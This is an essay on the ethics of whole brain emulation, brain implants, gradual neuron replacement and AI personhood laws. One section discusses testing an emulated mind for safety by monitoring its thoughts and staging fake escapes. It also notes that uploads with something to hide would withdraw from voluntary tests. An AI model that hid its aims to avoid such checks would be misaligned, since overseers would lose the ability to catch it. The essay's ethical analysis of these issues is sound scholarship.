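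*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* also gives reasons to doubt that a perfect upload would be more trustworthy than a language model. Researchers can already see a good deal of what happens inside language models, and by the time uploads exist, they will have put far more work into designing and testing these models. Uploads will probably also arrive after AI that can do most human intellectual work. The chips that run one upload could run at least 1,250 copies of a leading AI model, so a company would need a special reason to choose the upload.

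The research could be dangerous even if a finished upload would be safe. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that scientists will learn to imitate parts of the brain long before they can copy a person. AI companies could use those imitations to build more powerful systems that lack human values. In this view, solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be very good, but solving from 5% to 95% of them would be bad, and a project is much more likely to stop in that range.

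If researchers don't know how some neurons learn, they can train an artificial network to replace them. The resulting system might act like the scanned person for thirty seconds and then gradually diverge, because it wouldn't learn from experience the way a human does. It is easier to find a network that works than one that works the way the neurons did. The system might be very capable, but its builders could no longer argue that it was safe because it was human.

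The post concedes that mapping the brain's wiring may be less harmful than working out how the brain learns, and one commenter considers some wiring maps among the most promising projects for safety. A map can help researchers without giving them a learning method to put into an AI. But an upload made from the map alone couldn't form lasting memories, so mapping isn't enough to produce a useful one.

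Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, likewise think the order of discoveries matters. They argue that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They suggest more tentatively that scanning brains before fully understanding them may be safer, since more uploads would then exist at the start, which could prevent a few people from dominating through their copies. They also think much depends on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if uploads and their owners can protect their computers from theft. Publishing the software openly would help in that case, but may be more dangerous otherwise.

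AI has advanced enormously since 2014, while no one has emulated even a mouse, so it is too late for uploads to arrive before powerful AI, as Eckersley and Sandberg might have hoped they would. More modestly, uploads could help people improve AI safety later. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon suggested that emulation isn't a stable end state but might help people build safe AI. Using uploads this way would probably require governments to hold back other AI for years while engineers finished them.

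### Making an upload safe without wronging it

*Alignment* means getting an AI system's goals to match human values. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that the usual ways of achieving it would be terrible things to do to someone whose interests matter.

The main example is Emma, an emulation that an imaginary company called OpenMind creates in 2080. OpenMind combines scans of thousands of volunteers instead of uploading one person, and the first result is too incoherent to have clear beliefs or desires. Engineers adjust the emulation over the equivalent of millions of years of brain activity, until Emma can think like an ordinary adult. OpenMind then tests whether she is safe.

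| What OpenMind does | What this means for Emma |
|---|---|
| Deletes versions that turn out badly | It destroys persons |
| Makes her think she has escaped, to see what she does | It deceives her |
| Rewrites beliefs and goals it dislikes | It brainwashes her |
| Monitors her thoughts | It spies on her |
| Keeps her in sealed virtual worlds | It imprisons someone innocent |
| Limits abilities that might be dangerous | It stunts her development |

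Bradley and Saad identify four more wrongs: OpenMind creates Emma for its own purposes while knowing what it will do to her, makes her suffer, sells her labour without her free consent, and gives her no political voice. She may also be harmed in ways no human can imagine, because her mind has developed so unusually.

Giving Emma a great deal of pleasure would not cancel these wrongs, just as someone who steals $1,000 from a colleague still wrongs her even if he once helped her to get a large pay rise. OpenMind could also argue that a less ethical rival would otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad reply that if every company reasons like this, they create the race they all fear.

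Creating an Emma who *wants* to serve is a cleverer proposal, but it still requires the long training that is in dispute, because engineers can't install her values at the start. Emma also can't properly consent to that training, because consent has to be informed and the tests work only if she doesn't know about them.

Bradley and Saad allow that ethical alignment may be possible, and their argument holds even if it is uncertain whether Emma is conscious. The last stage of her testing takes about 10 billion years of experience, spread across many copies. If there were only a 1% chance that those years mattered as much as human ones, the expected total would still be equivalent to 100 million years of human experience. Even someone who distrusts such calculations should want a very good reason for taking that risk.

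A faithful upload of one person would avoid some of these problems. Nora could agree to the tests before her scan, and the upload would remember agreeing. It would also already have a working conscience, so nobody would have to create one by trial and error. But the upload might change its mind, and an ethical company would have to let it withdraw. Uploads with something to hide would have the strongest reason to withdraw, so voluntary tests would miss the ones most important to catch.

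A more human mind is easier to predict, but treating it like software is harder to justify. One reader of *3. Uploading* points out that scientists with complete access to an emulated brain could experiment on it, monitor it and edit it until it was safer than an ordinary AI. The reader calls this idea dystopian but would do it if humanity's survival were at stake. It may be the most practical way to make an upload safe, but it would mean doing most of what Bradley and Saad object to.

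The same difficulty will arise earlier with animals. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg's example that if pinching a real mouse's tail is cruel, a scientist who does it to an emulated mouse is acting on the same cruel impulse. Researchers who developed humane rules for emulated mice could build on those rules before they made an Emma.

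In *Sims and Vulnerability*, the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski argues that uploads' vulnerability depends more on how people design institutions than on individual ethics. That seems right, because a kind owner could go bankrupt and sell the computer to a cruel one. Bradley and Saad tentatively suggest legal protection, taxes on treatment that would be wrong if the system had interests, and bans on some types of system. They also raise the possibility of a worldwide pause on more advanced AI and emulations, though they admit it may be unrealistic.

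### One person, 1,000 copies and an election

Emma has no vote, and Bradley and Saad think this wrongs her because the law affects her as much as anyone. But if every copy could vote, people could create extra voters by making more copies.

Suppose Nora lives in a town with 1,999 other voters, and the town holds a referendum on cheap electricity for computers that run uploads. Of the others, 799 vote for it and 1,200 against. Nora is in favour, and so are her 1,000 copies.

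| Rule | Votes for | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy, and one for Nora | 1,800 | 1,200 | Passes with 60% |
| One vote per original person | 800 | 1,200 | Fails with 60% against |

Under the first rule, Nora's side wins because she could afford more copies than her neighbours. She could pause the copies after the election and restart them for the next one. Dearnaley's rule, one vote per original person, removes the incentive to make copies for their votes. If Nora died in the scan, her upload would inherit her vote, and any later copies would share it.

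Dearnaley leaves open how to share the vote. If each of the 1,001 gets an equal fraction, the woman keeps about a thousandth of her vote. Someone who disliked her politics could then steal her scan and all but disenfranchise her by running it 1,000 times. If they vote among themselves and the majority casts the whole vote, 501 of them can leave the other 500 with no say. A sensible law would at least not dilute anyone's vote because of copies made without permission.

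The rule also becomes less fair as the copies change. On their first day, 1,000 copies of Nora add very little to a debate beyond what Nora would say herself. After thirty years in different jobs and marriages, they may disagree about nearly everything, and it would be strange to tell one that another had already used part of her vote. The town could give each copy a full vote after 18 years of separate life, but it would have to count calendar years, because a copy running at 100 times human speed would live through 18 years in about 66 days.

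An 18-calendar-year wait would make manufacturing voters slow and expensive, but a patient rich person could still do it. The town could also limit how many copies anyone may make, a little like a country deciding how many immigrants to accept as citizens. None of these rules is perfectly fair, but a shared vote for recent copies and a full vote for each long-separated one seems better than either simple rule.

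Dearnaley would also count an original and her copies only once when adding up society's welfare, so torturing an original and her 1,000 copies would be no worse than torturing one person who had never been copied. But protection from torture, unlike a vote, gives nobody power over others, so there is no good reason to ration it.

Protecting copies from deletion is more complicated because it costs money. At the forum post's price, keeping 1,000 copies running at human speed would cost $40 million an hour. The town can't promise to pay that for anyone who decides to copy herself, so it would be reasonable to require Nora to set aside the money before she makes the copies. A cheaper guarantee would be to store a paused copy safely until someone could afford to run it again.

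Without such a guarantee, even a full vote might be worth little. Another reader of *3. Uploading* suggested that society could power down uploads that caused trouble, by which the reader meant saboteurs. An owner with that power could also switch off every upload that planned to vote against cheap electricity, then switch them back on after the election.

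## A person whose brain is replaced part by part

An upload runs on a computer from the start, but a person could also acquire an artificial brain gradually, if surgeons replaced one small part at a time while she continued her daily life. Today's brain implants replace almost none of the brain. They read its signals or send current into it, but even that can make it hard to tell who did something, or whether a device has changed someone's character.

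### Implants on sale and in trials

In March 2026 China became the first country to approve an invasive brain-computer interface for sale, according to Conventus Law's *China Clears World’s First Invasive Brain-Computer Interface For Commercial Use*. The roughly coin-sized device, NEO, sits in the skull with electrodes touching the membrane around the brain. It helps people with partial paralysis from a neck injury grasp objects. Users must be between 18 and 60, according to Isaacs-Thomas (2026) in *ICYMI*.

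Neuralink's implant is still experimental. In November 2026 US regulators let the company start a "pivotal" trial, which could support a later application to sell the device (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). People with ALS, which causes gradual paralysis, may be eligible. More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's studies. Flexible threads in the brain record the activity of neurons, and software turns the movements a person intends into computer commands (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). Patients with a rival implant from Paradromics can now connect it to their own phones and laptops without separate approval for each device (Shryock, 2026, *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface*).

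These devices are designed to do what the user already wants, so there is little reason to expect them to change the user's values. Someone who sends a cruel message through an implant is as responsible as someone who types it. A *deep brain stimulator* is more likely to affect character because it sends current into the brain through implanted electrodes. Doctors use it mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease and are testing it for depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder.

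### Whether stimulation changes how people behave

Some patients and relatives think deep brain stimulation changes the patient's personality. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few describe irritability, impulsiveness or growing selfishness after the operation. One man began to cry at films. Some of these changes disappeared within months, and others lasted.

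Ethicists have written a great deal about such changes, on rather little evidence. Gilbert and colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found that only 12.5% of the first-hand studies gave significant evidence linking stimulation to changes in personality, identity or agency, according to Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*. None of the eight primary studies on the question had a control group.

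Pugh and colleagues explain why better studies might not settle what causes the changes. Suppose a man's tremor improves and he becomes short-tempered, and both effects vanish when doctors switch the stimulator off. The current may have affected his temper directly, or he may have become less patient because he can move again and no longer wants his wife to manage his day. To tell these apart, researchers would need similar patients who had improved just as much without stimulation. Few such patients exist, since stimulation is often a last resort.

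Pugh and colleagues think the change itself matters more than its cause. That may be true for the man's wife, but the cause affects how much he is to blame. If he snaps at her because he has his independence back, he has as much control over his temper as anyone else, but he has less if the current has weakened his self-control.

Other studies have had mixed results. *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* followed 49 Parkinson's patients. After the operation, both the patients and their caregivers gave higher ratings to the traits the patients had most feared losing. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, however, 11 of 17 stimulation patients said they had become less conscientious, and 14 of their 17 relatives said the patient had become more neurotic.

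The second result is less worrying when compared with the study's other group, who had a drug pump instead of a stimulator. Ten of those 15 patients also reported becoming less conscientious, almost the same proportion. Patients in both groups were also answering from memory, typically about four years after treatment began in the stimulation group, and Parkinson's gets worse over time. A review of psychiatric brain surgery, *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, concludes that personality changes are not the norm and are typically mild and temporary. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, some change may be the aim. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that quieting the unwanted thoughts lets patients act more in line with their own desires.

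But brain stimulation sometimes causes serious changes in conduct. *On The Verge of the Hybrid Mind* (Soekadar, Chandler and colleagues, 2021) describes interviews with ten Parkinson's patients who had psychiatric side effects from stimulation, such as compulsive gambling, dangerous driving and loss of empathy. One man became irritable and crude and behaved in a sexualised way, but he regarded the changes as voluntary and welcomed them.

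He resembles Beth, the philosopher who fully endorsed the values her dean had secretly given her. But he presumably agreed to the operation, nobody was trying to change his values, and doctors can turn the current down. It is hard to decide whether to consult the man as he was before the stimulation or as he is now. Pugh and colleagues point out that a pill wears off between doses, so the patient can compare himself with and without the drug, whereas a stimulator usually runs all the time. He therefore decides whether to continue while it is affecting him.

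Doctors sometimes overrule such a patient. Soekadar and colleagues mention a young man with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose stimulator made him euphoric. He wanted to stay that way, but his doctors refused because they saw signs of addiction and doubted his judgment.

Blame should depend partly on what the patient knew. A man who gambles away his savings in the first weeks, before anyone has warned him of the risk, is like a driver whose new tablets unexpectedly make him drowsy. If the patient learns what the stimulator is doing and refuses to have it adjusted, he has a much weaker excuse, unless it has damaged his ability to make that choice.

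### When a decoder misreads an intention

Soekadar and colleagues belong to a research project called Hybrid Minds, which studies what happens when a brain and an AI system exchange information and adapt to each other. One of their examples is a wheelchair with a robotic arm. Sensors on the user's head detect that he wants to grasp a bottle, a camera finds the bottle, and an AI program works out how to bring it to his mouth and controls most of the movement.

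Suppose a paralysed man, Tom, uses a later version of the arm that can do more. A visitor insults him, and he pictures throwing his water at her but decides not to. The decoder misclassifies the thought as an intention, and the arm throws the water. On the standard theory of action, Tom didn't throw it, because an act has to come from an intention and he never intended to throw the water. The movement came from his brain, but that doesn't make it his act, since involuntary movements such as sneezes come from the brain too.

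If Tom meant to soak her, but the program aimed badly and hit her baby, then he acted and deserves blame for it, including some for hitting the baby. Other people in the room might not be able to tell the two cases apart.

The decoder's log would not settle the matter, because it contains the decoder's estimate of what Tom intended, and the court needs to establish whether that estimate was accurate. Soekadar and colleagues cite an American arson case in which the prosecution used data from a man's pacemaker because his heart rate didn't fit his story. A prosecutor might want to use Tom's log in the same way, but the pacemaker data was a measurement of the heart, not an inference about what the man intended. The problem gets worse with use, because Tom learns to produce signals that the decoder recognises while the decoder adapts to predict Tom. After a year, an engineer might be unable to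 say whether Tom or the decoder had caused the mistake.

Even a decoder that was right 99% of the time would get five commands wrong a day if Tom gave it 500. Soekadar and colleagues note that someone might be legally to blame for using an unpredictable device, but that some risk might also be legally acceptable when the medical need is strong. Tom can reasonably use the arm to drink, but he shouldn't use it to hold the baby.

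The manufacturer may try to avoid liability with a disclaimer in its software licence. This seems unfair to the visitor, who never agreed to the licence. Giving the decoder a share of the blame wouldn't help either, because something that can't be a moral agent can't be partially responsible, as Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

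The artificial hippocampus is probably the nearest thing to a replacement part for a human brain. In *Crossing the Border of Humanity* (ed. Michałowska, 2022), Woodrow Barfield describes a prototype that Theodore Berger and colleagues were developing to help people with Alzheimer's disease. Barfield adds that a device built for patients could later alter the memories of healthy people.

Chalmers takes this much further in his case for conscious uploads. He imagines a brain whose neurons are gradually replaced by devices with the same inputs and outputs. He calls the argument *fading qualia*, after the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience. Suppose Irene, a nurse, has all her neurons replaced in this way. If she ended up feeling nothing, her pain would have to vanish when a single neuron was replaced or fade along the way. If it faded, at some stage she would touch a hot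 pan and feel only a slight tingle, but still scream and sincerely judge that the pain was terrible, because the signals behind her judgment hadn't changed. Chalmers finds both possibilities very hard to believe, and concludes that she would probably still feel pain at the end.

A companion argument, about *dancing qualia*, concerns whether Irene's experiences might change instead of disappearing. Suppose the surgeons leave an old circuit beside its replacement, with a switch between them, and the new circuit makes tomatoes look blue. If someone flipped the switch back and forth, the tomato in front of her would look red, then blue, then red again, without her noticing any change. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the replacement would preserve the kind of experience she has, as well as the fact that she has some.

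The best objection to the fading qualia argument is that Irene's mistake may not be so hard to believe. People are usually reliable about whether they are in severe pain, but everyone we have checked had an ordinary brain, in which the pain itself may help to cause the report. Irene's devices guarantee the report whether or not there is any pain, so her sincerity is no longer evidence that she feels it. If her pain did fade, it would not be surprising that she was wrong in a way that no ordinary person is. The objection shows that we can't rule out fading just because it would be strange, since the operation is strange too, but it doesn't show that her pain would fade.

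Chalmers reasonably replies that if judgments about pain can stay exactly the same while the pain disappears, then the pain contributed less to those judgments than we thought. Anyone who insists "but I *know* that mine hurts" is relying on a judgment that Irene would also make. We can accept this consequence, but it is uncomfortable, and it makes Chalmers's conclusion the more likely one if the devices really do everything that neurons do. A biological naturalist can deny that silicon devices could ever do everything that neurons do.

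### The point at which she becomes artificial

Under Himma's test, an agent is artificial if other agents manufactured it. Irene's parents did not manufacture her, and replacing her neurons doesn't create a new agent unless the old one stops existing. If she survives the operations, she is a natural agent with an artificial brain, even when none of the original brain is left. If she doesn't survive, an artificial agent has replaced her, but it is hard to believe that replacing any single neuron would end her existence.

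The proportion of Irene's neurons that have been replaced is a natural measure of how artificial her brain is, but a poor guide to whether her decisions are her own. A device that copies a neuron does not introduce anyone else's aims. Soekadar and colleagues discuss a different kind of device, which would detect a patient's mood and adjust it automatically. If a company chose the target mood, a woman with one such implant might have less control over her values than Irene would with no living neurons.

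Most people would probably find it easier to believe that Irene survives gradual replacement than that she would survive a scanner that destroyed her brain and built a copy. Yet the two procedures could produce exactly the same artificial brain. Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of a brain each month for 100 months. A patient who survives each month survives the whole procedure, so anyone who thinks it is fatal has to say in which month the patient dies.

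The obvious difference is speed, but it seems strange for survival to depend on speed. At one neuron per second, replacing Irene's brain would take about 2,700 years. At 270 per second it would take ten years, and at a million per second, one day. Nobody has a good reason to pick one of these rates as the fastest she could survive.

Another difference is that a scanner might leave the original alive, or make two copies, whereas gradual replacement seems to leave only one candidate for being Irene. But if the surgeons kept the old neurons alive and later reassembled them in a second body, the woman in that body would have Irene's original brain, and Irene's husband would have spent eight years with someone else. Gradual replacement therefore looks safer partly because we assume that the surgeons throw the old neurons away, but what they do with those neurons shouldn't decide whether Irene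 is alive.

The best reason for treating the routes differently is that each new device joins an already working brain. A fire that spreads from log to log is arguably still the same fire after the first log has burnt away, whereas one lit elsewhere in the same pattern is a new fire. If a person is more like a process than a pattern, Irene has a better claim to have survived than a copy has. This also fits how people would treat her. If she had stolen from a patient before the first operation, hardly anyone would excuse the theft because she now had different neurons.

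### A living brain in a robot

Someone could also keep the brain and replace everything else. *The ethics of brain transplants and immortality* (Armstrong, 2012) discusses a ten-year project by the Russian media entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov to transplant human brains into robots and eventually upload human minds. The ten years have passed, and nobody has transplanted a human brain into a robot.

Armstrong expects immortality and brain transplants to have relatively little effect on society, because people would adapt. Armstrong thinks the real danger is uploading, since an uploaded mind can be copied, rewound and edited. This seems right. The transplants might not even bring immortality, because a living brain in a robot would presumably keep ageing.

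This robot would contain a person with memories, loyalties and a conscience, whereas the robot dog steered by human neurons has human cells but no human mind. The person would not be artificial by Himma's test, and even a biological naturalist could accept that the brain was conscious. The person's morality would be human at first, although losing glands and a gut could change their emotions, as it might for an upload. A man with steel hands who could no longer be bruised might also have to remind himself how easily other people bruise.

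He would be responsible for what he did, but he would face Tom's difficulty in every part of life, because each step and handshake would go through a decoder. He would also depend on whoever supplied the machine that kept his brain alive. If the supplier threatened to stop the service, that threat could excuse him, as a threat of deletion could excuse an upload.

### Whether artificial parts would change her morality

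Firt thinks full artificial agents would have different values from human communities. According to a psychology blog's summary of the article, Firt also considers how people who integrate more and more technology into themselves may come to sympathise more with the values of such agents.

Perfect replacement parts would not cause this shift by themselves. If Irene thought it wrong to lie to a dying patient before the operations, she will still think so afterwards, because the new parts produce the same signals. Any change has to come from parts that do something new or from how she lives with them.

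Stimulators do something new, and they occasionally change conduct. But the reported changes, such as gambling, selfishness and crying at films, all occur in people without implants too, and an electric current doesn't carry moral values. An implant that contained a language model and advised Irene all day would be more likely to influence her values, as a persuasive friend would. She might come to share some of the artificial agent's values, though these might really be the values of the company that trained it.

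Her circumstances could matter more than the parts. Soekadar and colleagues describe Neil Harbisson, an artist who hears colours through a device and co-founded an organisation that campaigns for the freedom to modify one's body. Someone whose memory depended on a company's software might similarly feel for an AI that its owner could switch off. But she could sympathise with the AI without adopting its values, as people often sympathise with a religious minority without adopting its faith. Artificial agents may also have no single set of values for her to adopt, since those with different makers and training could disagree as much as people do. Firt's suggestion is therefore plausible as a prediction about whom Irene would side with, but much less so about what she would think is right.

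### Laws that deny personhood to AI

Some American states have already tried to draw a legal line between people and machines. A 2022 Idaho law bars granting personhood to artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals or inanimate objects. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for a longer list of things. The list includes AI, inanimate objects, bodies of water, plants and nonhuman animals, and ends with a general clause covering other living things that are not human beings.

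Neither law mentions people with artificial brain parts. A court deciding what "artificial intelligence" covers might borrow the definition in the federal National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The table gives a likely reading for each hybrid, though no court has ruled on any of them.

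| Case | Would the laws deny it personhood? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI in a robot | Yes | It is a machine that pursues objectives people gave it |
| Human neurons steering a robot | Probably | The neurons are alive and human, but the whole system is largely a machine with objectives set by engineers |
| Anthrobot | Unclear in Idaho, probably in Utah | It is neither AI nor inanimate, and its cells are human, but it is not a human being |
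| Rat with human brain tissue | Yes | It is still a nonhuman animal |
| Uploaded human | Probably | It runs on a machine, though a lawyer could argue that nobody defined its objectives |
| Living human brain in a robot | Probably not | The brain belongs to a living human being |
| Irene, after the last operation | Unclear | She was a legal person beforehand, but now has a wholly artificial brain |

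The wording could matter a great deal to Irene. In Idaho she could argue that nobody needs to grant her personhood, because she has had it since birth. That argument is weaker in Utah, where the law also bars officials from recognising personhood in an AI, so she would have to show that she isn't an AI. She could point out that American law usually defines brain death by the loss of the brain's *functions*, and that hers have never stopped.

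For ordinary AI, these laws sensibly prevent a company from escaping a lawsuit by claiming that its chatbot is a separate person who should pay. The same laws would be much harsher for a conscious upload, which could be someone's property and have no right to challenge this in court.

Irene could have trouble with property law even if every court agreed that she was a person. Soekadar and colleagues ask whether a company could repossess an implant when its user stopped paying, and note that it would be odd to hold only a restricted licence to part of one's own mind. Legislators could address both problems by establishing that nobody loses personhood by receiving artificial parts, and that a part belongs to the patient once implanted. The software would need the same protection, because otherwise the company could switch off the device without removing it.
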